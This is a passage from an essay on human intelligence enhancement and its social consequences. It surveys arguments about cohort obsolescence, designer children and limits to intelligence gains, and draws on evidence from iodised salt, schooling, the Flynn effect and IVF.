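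In the slow case, a 50-year-old manager would be 7.5 IQ points behind a 25-year-old recruit, on top of the usual effects of age. Many managers today already supervise people who outscore them by more than that. In the fast case, the gap would be 50 points, the same as between an average person now and someone with an IQ of 150, which about one person in 2,300 exceeds. In that case, firms could hardly keep a rule that the longest-serving employee makes the decisions.

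Sparrow's figure of two or three years at the peak would require even faster progress. If a person's peak ends when the newest recruits are one standard deviation ahead, it would last 7.5 years at a gain of 2 points a year, and 50 years, longer than most careers, at a gain of 0.3. For the peak to last only two or three years, *g* would have to be between 5 and 7.5 points a year. A stricter definition of the peak would shorten it, but under this one Sparrow's figure looks pessimistic even for the fast case.

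**Parental authority.** Parents aged 30 when their child was born would be nine points behind in the slow case, and many parents already raise children cleverer than themselves. At 60 points behind, they might struggle to follow their teenager's reasoning at all. They would still have money, legal authority and experience, but they would have gained much of that experience at school and work with very different abilities from their child's. Sparrow thinks older people might eventually find it hard even to communicate with the young.

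The economist Dan Klein similarly worries that designer babies would make the human past foreign to later generations. A reply on Econlib argues that economic growth since 1900 has already done this, and that the world is better for it. This is a fair point about culture in general, but growth took several generations to make the past foreign. If enhancement moved fast, children would find their own parents foreign while still living with them.

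Parents would also have to decide when to have a child. Waiting five years would add 1.5 points in the slow case, which hardly seems worth it, but ten in the fast case. The same reasoning would apply again five years later, so parents who always followed it would end up too old to have children.

### How fast the techniques could improve

The fast case depends on *g*, and Schaefer (2019), in *Towards Realism about Genetic Enhancement*, argues that gene editing will not improve nearly that quickly. Intelligence has thousands of genetic influences, so editors would have to change many of them in one embryo to have much effect, and this would almost certainly alter other traits too. Schaefer expects enhancement in our lifetimes to consist mostly of changes to single genes, each accounting for a very small percentage of the variation in IQ.

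Testing would also be slow, because researchers could not confirm that the 2035 version was better than the 2030 version until the children had grown up, in the 2050s. If clinics released a new version every year, they would be selling each one before anyone knew whether it was an improvement, and some might turn out to be worse than earlier versions.

Embryo selection would avoid part of this delay, because researchers can check a polygenic score against living adults, and clinics could then adopt a better score without waiting for a new generation. Schaefer's argument is therefore stronger against editing than against selection. Parents and employers might also act on unconfirmed predictions, so a teenager could lose status to younger children who were no cleverer.

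Schaefer's other objection is that trade-offs would prevent people from ranking cohorts on a single scale. For example, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced the birth of the first babies with edited DNA in 2018, had tried to make them resistant to HIV, but the change he was aiming for may make people more vulnerable to West Nile virus. Sparrow expects cohorts to improve on each trait separately, so that people would still see the newer ones as better overall. Trade-offs would make that less likely, but they would not protect older workers much if employers cared mainly about one trait and later cohorts had more of it.

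### Living with obsolescence

The philosopher John Danaher, in *Embracing Human Obsolescence*, accepts that rapid obsolescence is a problem for supporters of enhancement but thinks people could learn to live with it. He argues that obsolescence devalues people only in a society that judges them by what they produce. He thinks robots and AI threaten human usefulness more immediately than edited children do, and already give societies a reason to stop judging people that way. People could instead find value in relationships, play and personal satisfaction. They could also choose different enhancements, such as a greater capacity for playfulness, which would not leave anyone behind in quite the same sense.

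Danaher's proposal would remove much of the shame of being overtaken, but a 35-year-old whom nobody wanted to employ would still need money to live on. The proposal would therefore need a way to provide an income that did not depend on people's rank in the labour market. Parents would also have to agree to it, and those who chose playfulness over reasoning would be risking their child's career if employers still hired on ability.

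Savulescu thinks governments have more choices than Sparrow allows. They could cap enhancements, distribute them fairly or treat citizens as equals whatever their abilities. He also mentions a proposal by two other bioethicists, Gray and Gorin, to tax enhancement. In *Genomic Obsolescence* (2019), Klincewicz and Frank likewise expect law and economic policy to protect people who fall behind. They add that many societies respect the elderly, so the young do not always lose respect for people less capable than themselves.

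Sparrow anticipated the comparison with age. He says that ageing is slow and happens to everyone, and that older people can have the same abilities as younger ones for much of their lives. How far each side is right depends partly on the rate of progress. Societies that respect a grandparent with a failing memory could probably respect someone who is 7.5 points behind, as would happen at the slower rate. But they have no experience of healthy 40-year-olds who have fallen far behind almost every new adult, as would happen at the faster one.

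### Children designed by their parents

In *The Future of Human Nature*, published in English in 2003, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that genetic enhancement would blur the difference between being born and being made. This objection has little to do with who gets ahead. Parents normally treat a child as a future equal whom they will have to persuade, but when they choose a genome, they treat the embryo more as an engineer treats a material. A teenager can argue with her parents about a strict upbringing and reject it, but she cannot undo their choice of her genes. Habermas thought people could see themselves as free and equal only if nobody else had decided their genetic make-up.

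This objection depends little on whether the edit works. *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas* explains that Habermas was mainly concerned with what happens when a child learns that her parents chose her genes. "The change would take place in the mind," he wrote. If a couple ordered an edit to produce a mathematician and their child had no gift for numbers, she would still know they had ordered it.

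Habermas's objection is about who is the author of a life, whereas Sparrow's rat race is about competition, and either problem could arise without the other. If gene editing gave every newborn ten extra points and never improved, later cohorts would not overtake one another, but every child would live with the parents' decision. If better nutrition in pregnancy raised each year's newborns by two points, older workers would fall behind as in the table, though no parent would have designed a child. Habermas's objection to gene editing would be the same whether it added 0.3 points a year or 2.

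Sparrow argues in his 2019 paper that a person with obsolete genes would seem more like a product, because things become obsolete when someone makes them for a purpose and then makes a better version. Parents who set out to give their child the best would also fail by their own standards as soon as better children arrived. Sparrow expects that they would still love the child, but he doubts that they could always hide their disappointment.

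Savulescu replies that an embryo is not yet the future person, and that parents can edit an embryo and still treat the resulting child as an equal. He quotes the commentators Riddle and Butler, who say that a person cannot be obsolete, although some of a person's abilities can be obsolete for a particular purpose. Sparrow agrees that people would keep their own goals, but maintains that they would belong to a kind of thing that its makers continually improve, and that this would change how people understood themselves.

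Klincewicz and Frank separate that claim about self-understanding from the claim that people would actually lose moral status, for which they find no good argument. A more powerful engine does not change whether a car may break the speed limit, and a greater ability to reason does not change whether a person has rights. They also note that in vitro fertilisation once seemed to turn children into products, yet the children born from it have not lost their moral standing. The example is reassuring about rights but is weaker evidence against Habermas, because most parents who used the procedure wanted a child and did not specify its abilities.

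Competition could make Habermas's problem worse by influencing which traits parents choose. *Cognitive gene enhancements and the capitalist meritocracy* (2026) warns that parents might shape children to fit whatever the economy rewards, including its prejudices, and that people could become "the GMO corn of the capitalist meritocracy". Unlike an adult who drinks coffee to get through a working day, a child whose genes were chosen for the same purpose could not stop. In the slow case, parents could ignore the job market with little loss. At two points a year, parents who wanted to leave their daughter's abilities to chance would know that almost every applicant born ten years later was likely to be ahead of her, and they might feel they had no real choice.

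## The case that large gains are out of reach

Sparrow's rat race and Good's intelligence explosion both depend on large gains in intelligence, and many scientists and writers doubt that anyone can produce them. Some of their arguments are based on evolution and apply only to brains. Others, which also apply to machines, are that intelligence is not a single quantity, that it may have a ceiling, and that forecasters have put too much trust in the history of computing.

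### Evolution and the cost of a better brain

A seemingly trivial change to one type of receptor in the brain can improve memory. The psychologists Hills and Hertwig, in *Why Aren't We Smarter Already*, ask why people have not evolved such abilities if they are so useful. Simple improvements have had a very long time to evolve, so one that has not evolved probably has a hidden drawback. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* compares intelligence with height. It might be nice to be eight feet tall, but most hearts could not pump blood that high.

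Breeding experiments on animals have found costs of this kind. *The quick are the dead* describes fruit flies that were bred to learn better but lived shorter lives and competed less well as larvae. Guppies bred for large brains did better at a number task but tended to have fewer offspring. But the costs depend on the surroundings, since the large-brained guppies survived better when they lived with predators.

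The evidence in people is more encouraging. *Evolutionary and differential psychology* finds very few trade-offs that make higher intelligence a disadvantage. It attributes much of the variation in intelligence to harmful mutations, which keep arising and which selection removes only gradually. If that is right, some people are cleverer partly because they carry fewer of these mutations, and giving others the same advantage need not involve a trade-off. This fits the finding that people with higher scores in youth tend to be healthier later. But this evidence covers only the existing human range, so it is little guide to what would happen to someone with an IQ of 200.

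In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) turn the evolutionary doubt into a test. They compare evolution to a great engineer and ask of any proposed enhancement, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" If nobody can answer, they advise great caution. They think there are three kinds of good answer.

Conditions have changed since the human brain evolved. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and about 60% in newborns. When food was scarce, a brain that used more energy could have starved its owner. The birth canal also limited the size of a baby's head. Many people now have plenty of food and access to caesarean sections, so a change that once killed mothers or babies might be fairly safe today.

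Evolution may also have failed to produce some enhancements because people want things that do not help them reproduce. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), an updated version of the argument, uses the example of contraceptives. Selection would hardly favour an easy way to switch off fertility, but many people are glad to have one. The same could be true of some gains in intelligence, because intelligence now tends to go with economic success and with having fewer children.

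The remaining answer is that evolution could not have made the change. No animal could have grown a high-performance silicon chip, however useful it might have been. Evolution can also be too slow. By Bostrom and colleagues' figures, a mutation that raises reproductive success by 0.1% needs 9,200 generations to spread from one in 10,000 of the population to half of it. At 25 years a generation, that is 230,000 years, most of the time modern humans have existed. A useful variant could therefore still be rare even if it does no harm.

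Some proposals do badly on the test. Stimulants let people sleep less, but sleep does more than save energy, and nobody fully understands what else it does. The mice that learned better also seemed to feel more pain, which is the kind of drawback the test is meant to flag.

The bioethicists Powell and Buchanan object that the test treats evolution as a better designer than it is. Bostrom and colleagues reply that this would only make the test too strict. The test would raise more false alarms, but an enhancement that passed would look safer.

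This is a good reply to the claim that no enhancement can work, but it does not show that the gains would be large. Brain size, for example, correlates at about 0.4 with mental ability, so a brain one standard deviation larger than average goes with an IQ about six points higher. Even if size caused all of that difference, a gain of 30 points would require a brain five standard deviations larger than average, a size found in only about one person in 3.5 million. Modest changes to brain growth would probably add a few points.

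These limits on brains do not apply to machines, as *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* argues in reply to writers who think they do. A data centre can be larger than a brain that must pass through the birth canal, and it can use as much electricity as its owner can buy. Because machines don't face the same limits, progress in AI does not answer the evolutionary doubt about enhancing brains.

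### Whether "smarter than human" means anything

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, objects to the idea of a ladder of intelligence with ants near the bottom, people higher up and future machines above them. He asks how anyone would rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it cannot do most of what people do. Kelly concludes that minds differ in many separate ways and that "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

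Kelly also argues from engineering that designers cannot make a product the best at everything, because improving one feature usually means giving up some of another. He expects a mind that does everything to do none of it very well. He thinks human minds are specialised too, and only seem general to us because we have met so few other kinds.

For people, the evidence is mostly against him, because Carroll found a general component in every set of test data. It therefore makes sense to say that one person is more intelligent than another, though this leaves out a lot. But Chalmers warned that abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines, and they may not go together in squirrels either.

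However, some comparisons between minds don't need a single scale. A machine that did better than a person at every task would be smarter, whichever tasks mattered most. The comparison is unclear only when each is better at something. Kelly expects that this will always be the case, and points out that 200 years after the industrial revolution no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task. But separate machines for spinning, digging and hauling were enough to transform working life, so his example works against him if the question is about the social order.

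Later AI systems have also weakened his engineering argument. When he wrote, the best systems were mostly specialized, and a program that played Go at a superhuman level could not translate a letter. By late 2026 a single model could translate a letter, write software, prove new theorems and explain a tax form. Such models are still better at some tasks than others, but their breadth has not made them mediocre at everything.

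People still disagree about what these models have gained. Ord describes AI researcher François Chollet's view that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently, rather than the number of skills someone has. By this definition, a model that needs far more text than any person could read might do a lawyer's work and still count as less intelligent than the lawyer. That matters for theories of intelligence, and perhaps for how well the model would cope with an unfamiliar case, but the lawyer could still lose clients to the model.

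### Faster minds and better minds

Many arguments for an intelligence explosion rely on computers getting faster. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter argues that a faster mind is not necessarily more intelligent. He imagines a simulated world of simulated people. If engineers doubled the speed of the whole simulation, its inhabitants would notice only that the world outside had slowed down. They would make the same decisions as before and be no cleverer.

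If one mind is sped up while its surroundings stay the same, it has more time to think about each piece of information, so it should make better decisions. But Hutter suspects there is a limit to how much anyone can get out of limited information, as Yudkowsky's astronomers would find while waiting for telescope time. Hutter also says humans are more intelligent than dogs, not just faster, even if nobody can say exactly why.

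The distinction between thinking faster and being more intelligent is a problem for predictions of godlike machines, but it gives less reason to think that jobs are safe. A machine no more intelligent than an accountant but 100 times as fast could still do the work of 100 accountants.

To ask whether intelligence has a maximum, Hutter uses a definition that he developed with Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and give each agent π a score:

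Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

Here *V* is the agent's expected performance in an environment μ, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes μ. The sum runs over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe gets about a thousandth of the weight. The total always lies between 0 and 1. An ideal agent called AIXI has the highest possible score, but no real computer could run it.

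Under this definition, intelligence has a ceiling. Hutter's simplest example is a world in which the only activity is noughts and crosses. Once a player has learned never to lose, it cannot play any more intelligently, however fast its computer. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but finding it takes so much computing that real players can only get closer to it.

A ceiling on intelligence might not make much practical difference. Suppose successive chess programs score 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 on a scale where perfect play is 1. Progress seems to be levelling off. If we convert each score *I* to 1/(1 − *I*), the same programs score 10, 100 and 1,000, and progress seems explosive. Hutter finds the first scale more natural for chess, but adds that a tiny advantage can decide who wins, as a split second does in a race. The same could be true of jobs and university places, which go to whoever is ahead.

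The more important question is how far below the ceiling people are. Kelly asks, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" Hutter cannot rule this out but doubts it, and he sees no good reason to think that humans are near even the biological maximum. Human heads may have stopped growing because of the size of the birth canal rather than any limit on thought, which supports his view. Machines have made Kelly's suggestion much harder to defend by showing that people are not at the maximum in some fields. Chess and Go programs play far better than any person, and by late 2026 AI systems had solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades.

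Machines could still stop improving well before reaching the limits of intelligence. Ord lists several lower limits, including the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network and the available training data. Developers have made much of their recent progress by training models on problems whose answers a computer can check. Ord warns that performance may level off where no such check exists. Mathematics and programming suit this kind of training well, but calming a frightened patient or running a school may not. If he is right, machines could overtake people in some professions long before others.

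Hutter thinks physical and biological limits probably prevent drugs and genetic engineering from causing a runaway intelligence explosion. Those limits leave room for smaller gains, and a rise of 30 IQ points would change schools and careers without being anything like a singularity. Sparrow also accepts that living bodies have limits, but thinks people are unlikely to get close to them for many decades.

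### Forecasts borrowed from computing

The remaining doubt is how anyone could know that large gains are coming. Many forecasts start from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Sparrow objects to treating this as a rule for all technology. Besides cancer survival and fusion power, he mentions software speed and the discovery of new antibiotics, neither of which has grown exponentially. As an analogy, he imagines philosophers in Ming dynasty China, after a long peace, looking forward to a future without war.

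People have made the mistake of expecting Moore's law to hold outside computing before. According to Crooked Timber's *Silicon Valley is the Church of Moore’s Law* (2023), the futurist George Gilder wrongly insisted in the 1990s that telecommunications networks would follow a version of it. Embryology is much further from computing than telecommunications is, and embryo editing is also slow to test.

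Kelly made a similar complaint about AI in 2017. He said that only the resources going into it were growing exponentially, and that he could find no evidence that its abilities were. When he asked Kurzweil about this, Kurzweil replied that each new level of ability takes exponentially more computing, so the levels arrive at a steady pace.

This objection is now much weaker for machines. The research organisation METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long a skilled person would take. Ord notes that this length has grown exponentially in recent years, or perhaps faster. Forecasters can now track ability directly instead of guessing how faster chips will affect it. But METR's tasks are routine professional work on a computer, and Ord points out that a system could become perfectly reliable at them and still be poor at learning from experience.

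The trend could also slow, because exponential growth is often the first part of an S-shaped curve that levels off near a ceiling. In the standard version, the percentage growth rate at level *A* is *k*(1 − *A*/*K*), where *K* is the ceiling and *k* is the starting rate. At 1% of the ceiling, growth is 99% as fast as it would be with no ceiling, and at 10% it is 90% as fast, so someone watching the early years could easily miss the difference.

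Sparrow's objection is as strong as ever for brains, because there is no comparable record of progress to extend. The Intrinsic Perspective's *superintelligence is a free lunch* quotes the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who points out that plenty of people have IQs of 130 and some have 160, but none of them has managed to raise another person's from 70 to 100. Chiang meant this as an argument against self-improving machines, but it is rather weak there because engineers can alter any part of a neural network and run it again the same day. Nobody can do that with a brain, so it is a better argument against expecting rapid gains in people. The nearest thing to a trend in human intelligence is the rise in test scores during the twentieth century, which at 0.3 points a year would take a hundred years to cover Chiang's 30 points.

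## The case that societies would adapt

Some people expect gains in intelligence but doubt they would cause much upheaval. In *Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), Bostrom and Sandberg describe education as an enhancement that people have practised for thousands of years. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and John Harris similarly compare enhancement to writing and computers. They think societies have already adapted to several large increases in what people can do with their minds, and could adapt to more.

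Harris also compares enhancement to artificial light. Lamps let people work at night, which put pressure on others to do the same. Governments responded by limiting working hours rather than banning lamps.

These comparisons depend on a broad definition of enhancement. Bostrom and Roache point out that if an enhancement can be outside the body, every tool counts as one, including glasses or an assistant who handles paperwork. This makes precedents easy to find, but some are not very close. A person of 50 can learn to use a computer and lend it to a colleague, but nobody can acquire an embryo's gene edit later in life or lend it to someone else.

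Literacy is a closer match, because learning to read changes how the brain processes language and people usually do it in childhood. Bostrom and Sandberg note that states force children to learn to read, and that adults who cannot read are severely disadvantaged, yet hardly anyone objects. They add that if other enhancements become equally normal, public support for people who refuse them may shrink. Even a society that adapted well might be hard on people who refused enhancement.

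### Benefits for everyone else

The main reason to expect societies to welcome enhancement is that clever people can be useful to others. If a chemist invents a better battery, millions of people who could never have invented it can buy one. Buchanan adds that some mental skills, unlike positional goods, become more valuable as more people have them. Reading, for example, is not much use in a village where nobody writes.

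Bostrom and Sandberg think even a small general gain would matter. If everyone gained three IQ points, the share of people above 130 on the original scale would rise from 2.3% to 3.6%, and the share below 70 would fall from 2.3% to 1.4%. More people could do difficult research, and fewer would struggle at school. The benefits might be large enough that governments could subsidise enhancement for poor people, as they now subsidise schools, and leave everyone better off.

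They also cite an estimate that one extra IQ point goes with 2.1% more income for men and 3.6% more for women. This is weaker evidence of a public benefit than it seems, because some of the extra income may come from beating rivals to well-paid jobs. Better evidence comes from cases where many people gained together.

### Iodine in salt

A lack of iodine early in pregnancy permanently damages the child's brain. Iodine deficiency was common in the early 1920s around the Great Lakes and in the north-west of the United States, where the soil contains little iodine. The deficiency also causes goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland in the neck. Salt companies began adding iodine in 1924 to prevent goitre, and they may not have known that the iodine would affect intelligence.

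Feyrer, Politi and Weil (2013), in *The Cognitive Effects of Micronutrient Deficiency*, compared men born before and after salt was iodised, in areas with high and low rates of goitre. They took the goitre rates from medical examinations of First World War recruits and looked at the records of about two million men who joined the army in the 1940s. Few records included test scores, so they used assignment to the Army Air Forces as a rough sign of ability, because the air forces got more than their share of high scorers for much of the war. In high-goitre areas, the chance of joining the air forces rose by between 2.5 and 8.7 percentage points for men born in 1925 and 1926, relative to other areas. The average chance was 14%.

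From this, Feyrer and his co-authors estimate that IQ rose by about 15 points in the most deficient quarter of the population, and by 3.5 points nationally. The conversion is rough. In their model of how the army chose recruits, a 15-point gain corresponds to a rise of 4.1 percentage points, so their lowest figure would imply a gain of only eight or nine points. They reject their highest figure as implausible. The evidence that there was an effect is stronger than the evidence for its size. When they repeated the analysis with 58 other disorders in place of simple goitre, only six gave the same pattern, and all six had some possible link to iodine or the thyroid.

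A gain of 15 points within about two years is much faster than the two points a year in the fast case of Sparrow's rat race. In the worst-affected areas, a man born in 1926 would have outscored a neighbour born in 1923 about three times in four. Yet schools and families coped, and economists did not estimate the size of the gain until almost ninety years later.

This is encouraging, but the gain happened only once, and it brought children up to a level already normal elsewhere. Nobody knew which children had benefited, so employers could not favour them. Parents who paid for an enhancement, by contrast, might well mention it on a school application.

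A sudden supply of iodine can make the thyroid dangerously overactive in people who have long lacked it, and Feyrer and colleagues estimate that this killed at least 10,000 people between 1925 and 1942. Most of them were older people, who got the iodine too late for it to improve their intelligence.

In *When It Rains It Pours*, Adhvaryu, Bednar and colleagues compared people exposed to iodised salt before birth with slightly older people who were not, in states with high and low iodine deficiency. They found that exposure raised income by 11% and full-time work by 0.9 percentage points, mostly among young women. The higher earnings suggest that people gained real ability, not just skill at taking tests, although better health may explain part of the increase. Feyrer and colleagues found no effect on how long people stayed in education.

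### Extra years of school

Cleverer pupils tend to stay at school longer, so researchers cannot measure schooling's effect on intelligence just by comparing people with more and less of it. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people, from three kinds of study that try to get round this problem. Some studies compared people who had similar test scores in childhood but went on to have different amounts of schooling. Others used changes in the law that kept pupils at school for longer. The rest used the cut-off date for starting school, which puts children of almost the same age in different school years.

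| Type of study | IQ points per extra year | After correcting for publication bias | Average age when tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar childhood scores | 1.2 | 1.1 | 63 |
| Change in the law | 2.1 | 1.4 | 48 |
| Cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 | 4.2 | 10 |

The largest figure is the least useful for judging lasting change. Many of the tests behind it covered school subjects, which showed bigger gains, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study of this kind that followed children into adulthood. The gains from changes in the law were no smaller at age 71 than at 18, but in the studies that used childhood scores, the gain fell from about 2.2 points at age 18 to 0.5 at 83.

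Even the smallest figure in the table may be too high. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability* finds that the apparent benefit of higher education shrinks once researchers allow for errors in the earlier test. For example, a bright girl might score low on that test because she had a bad day, then go to university anyway. Her higher score later in life would look like a result of her studies.

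Between 1955 and 1972, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine. Municipalities made the change in different years, which created a good natural experiment. In *Schooling in adolescence raises IQ scores*, Brinch and Galloway compared places that had changed with places that had not, using the scores of 107,223 men who took the army's test at about 19. They found that the reform raised the average by 0.6 points. Most pupils already stayed on past the old leaving age, so the reform added an average of only 0.16 years of schooling. Dividing 0.6 by 0.16 gives about 3.7 points for each extra year.

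That figure is correct only if longer schooling caused the whole gain. The reform also introduced a standard academic curriculum, so better teaching may have caused some of it. The 0.6 points are more reliable. When Brinch and Galloway pretended that the reform had happened two years earlier or later, they found no significant effect.

The Norwegian reform mainly helped pupils who would otherwise have left school at about 14, including some in rural areas who had lived too far from an academic school. In general, though, schooling does not seem to narrow the differences between children. Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, studied 6,567 children aged 9 to 11 and found that school helped them by similar amounts whether they were rich or poor and whether their polygenic scores were high or low.

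Schooling may improve particular skills rather than general ability. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, used data on 1,091 Scots who took part in a follow-up at about age 70, most of whom had taken an intelligence test at 11. If education had raised general ability, it should have improved scores on all ten of the later tests, especially those that depend most on general ability. A model in which it improved scores on seven of the tests separately fitted the results better. The other three tested working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. But Judd and colleagues found that schooling improved working memory in children, so the matter is not settled.

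### A century of rising scores

Iodine and schooling probably both contributed to a much larger change, which psychologists call the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. Test scores rose by about three points a decade for most of the twentieth century. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects*, a study of German students, puts the worldwide gain at about 30 points between 1909 and 2013. In some countries the pace reached seven or eight points a decade, according to *Wait, Where’s the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*

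General intelligence is unlikely to have risen by 30 points. If it had, the average person in 1909 would have had an IQ of 70 by the standards of 2013, when only one person in 44 scored lower, yet people in 1909 ran railways and built aircraft. Some researchers call the gains "hollow" because they think people have become better at certain kinds of test without becoming more intelligent.

Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, examined the scores of 1,187 twins from Louisville, Kentucky, who took three editions of the same test between 1957 and 1999. A rise in general ability alone should have raised scores most on the tests that depend on it most. Scores on the visual and practical puzzles rose more than this would predict, and scores on the verbal tests rose less. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports that scores in Austria rose between 2005 and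 2018 while the links between abilities weakened. Giangrande and colleagues warn, however, that weaker links between tests do not prove that general ability failed to rise.

The Flynn effect is awkward evidence for optimists because nobody has a reliable figure for how much of the rise in IQ scores was a real gain in intelligence. Part of it probably was, since better nutrition and the end of iodine deficiency must have helped some people's brains. Societies had much less to absorb if most of the rise wasn't real, but if it was, they absorbed a very large enhancement, though they had a century to do it.

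The rise in test scores has now stopped or reversed in several countries. According to *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, Norwegian conscripts' scores rose until the mid-1990s, then their arithmetic and vocabulary declined sharply. Scores have fallen in Denmark and Finland too. Suggested causes include reliance on digital tools for calculation, outdated vocabulary questions and larger families among less able people. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* mentions the possibility that nutrition and medical care have already produced most of the gains they can. If deliberate enhancement levelled off in the same way, Sparrow's rat race would end.

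German students' scores on reasoning tests also fell between 2012 and 2022, which makes it harder to judge the effect of closing schools during the pandemic. *Students’ intelligence test results after six and sixteen months of irregular schooling* found that German pupils tested in 2020 scored 6.5 points below those tested in 2012, but the closures may not explain the whole gap.

### How schooling changed family life

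Mass schooling changed far more in society than test scores. In the early nineteenth century, many children in Europe and North America worked on farms, in workshops or in factories. Compulsory schooling took them away from that work, and their families lost the income. The demographer John Caldwell argued in 1980 that this made children expensive rather than useful, and so encouraged parents to have fewer. English couples who married in the 1860s had about six children on average, while those who married in the 1920s had just over two. Contraception and lower child mortality also played a part, and their effects are difficult to separate from those of schooling.

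The Norwegian reform had a smaller effect of the same kind. The economists Sandra Black, Paul Devereux and Kjell Salvanes found that it reduced teenage births. Two extra years at school could change when people started a family, even while raising the average IQ by less than a point.

Mass schooling also helped create the social order that enhancement might upset. It normalized grouping children by year of birth and expecting job applicants to have certificates. Many children learned to read when their parents could not, which created a version of the gap between parents and children that worries Sparrow. Yet parents kept most of their authority, perhaps because reading was only one of the things children needed to learn.

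This history supports both sides. Buchanan and Harris can argue that people adapted and most ended up better off. Those who expect disruption can reply that childhood, work and family size changed enormously, which is what they mean by upsetting the social order. The disagreement is partly about what counts as upset, since a change can be both disruptive and good. The rest is about speed, because mass schooling spread over several generations and enhancement might spread faster.

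### The acceptance of in vitro fertilisation

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) is the supporters' favourite example of opposition that faded. In 1971 Kass argued that doctors could not know whether the procedure would harm the children. Most Americans disapproved of the idea until 1978, when Louise Brown, the first baby conceived this way, was born in England. Opinion soon turned in favour of IVF. Bostrom and Sandberg note that the psychological harms critics predicted did not appear. More than ten million babies have now been born through IVF.

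People may come to accept an enhancement that they dislike in today's surveys, as they came to accept in vitro fertilisation. But in vitro fertilisation gave infertile couples something that other couples already had, and the other couples lost nothing by it. If some parents had children with an extra 20 IQ points, other parents might worry about their own children's chances of a university place, and could feel forced to use the enhancement even if they accepted the practice.

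Some of the early opposition may have come from a preference for whatever was already normal. Bostrom and Ord devised a "reversal test" for this bias. Anyone who thinks more intelligence would be bad should ask whether less would be good. If both seem bad, they need to explain why the present level is best. This is a fair challenge to someone who thinks a cleverer society would be worse to live in. It is a weaker reply to worries about disruption, because a large change in either direction could upset people's plans even if they liked the result.

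### More power to do harm

Savulescu supports enhancement in general, but he and the Swedish philosopher Ingmar Persson argue that raising intelligence could be dangerous unless people also become more moral. In a 2008 paper and their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they say that science keeps making it easier for small groups to cause mass deaths, for example with an engineered virus. Cleverer people would speed up the science and find it easier to use, while human morality, which evolved in small communities, has not kept pace. Persson and Savulescu therefore want urgent research into moral enhancement, including drugs or genetic changes that might make people more altruistic and fair.

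A rough calculation shows why some people worry about a small malicious minority. Suppose one person in ten million wants to kill as many people as possible. In a world of eight billion, that is 800 people. If a workable plan required an IQ of 145 and malice were unrelated to intelligence, about one of the 800 could carry it out. If everyone gained 15 IQ points, about 18 could.

The number of people clever enough to design vaccines and catch the plotters would rise by the same factor. Persson and Savulescu think this would not be enough, because doing harm is usually easier than doing good. A driver could kill several people in a minute on almost any day, but might never get the chance to save as many.

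Harris replies that reason and education are the best moral enhancements available. Racism, for instance, depends partly on false beliefs, and people can learn that these beliefs are false. He also objects to treatments that would make people unable to do wrong, because someone who could not have acted badly deserves no credit for acting well. He calls the ability to do wrong the "freedom to fall", borrowing from Milton. Delaying intelligence enhancement also carries a risk, since people may need more intelligence to deal with pandemics and other dangers that nobody planned.

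Persson and Savulescu answer that a person who feels more sympathy for others is no less free than one who feels little. This seems right for mild changes in motivation, though not for a treatment that made bad choices impossible. Harris's confidence in education is also open to doubt. Bostrom and Sandberg, who favour enhancement, admit that education can produce fanatics and "cynical manipulators" as well as better thinkers.

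Evidence from the twentieth century is mixed. The psychologist Steven Pinker has suggested that the rise in abstract reasoning helped people see things from others' point of view, and so contributed to a long decline in violence. But in the same century, highly intelligent scientists built nuclear weapons, and a single attack could now kill millions. People might therefore be in more danger even if they are kinder on average.

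### Gains without a precedent

Iodine, schooling and the Flynn effect give little idea of how societies would cope with people far cleverer than anyone alive today. Iodised salt gave children in Michigan an advantage that children near the sea already had. The Norwegian reform gave some pupils an education that others were already getting. In Denmark, scores rose most among the lowest scorers. Teachers and employers already had experience of people at all these levels, but they have none of people with an IQ of 200, whose managers or doctors might be unable to check their reasoning.

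These gains also reached much of the population. Salt companies could not afford to make separate salt for Michigan, so they sold iodised salt nationwide, and rich and poor families could buy the same packet. Governments also made schooling compulsory. Writing is a better guide to what might happen if only a few people had an advantage. For most of writing's five-thousand-year history, only a small minority could read, and rulers relied on scribes and officials to tax and govern everyone else. Those societies were often stable, but it took a very long time for most people to share the benefits.

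## Whether drugs and brain stimulation raise intelligence in healthy adults

Many healthy adults already take drugs in the hope of thinking better. *Beyond attention* cites a global survey in which 14% of people said they had taken drugs such as methylphenidate for this purpose in the past year, up from 5% in 2015. If these drugs raised intelligence by much, they would already be affecting society.

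### How the drugs act

Most of the research covers methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin), dextroamphetamine and modafinil. Doctors prescribe the first two for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and modafinil for narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep during the day. All three increase the activity of dopamine and noradrenaline, chemicals that brain cells use to signal to one another. Dopamine matters for motivation and noradrenaline for wakefulness.

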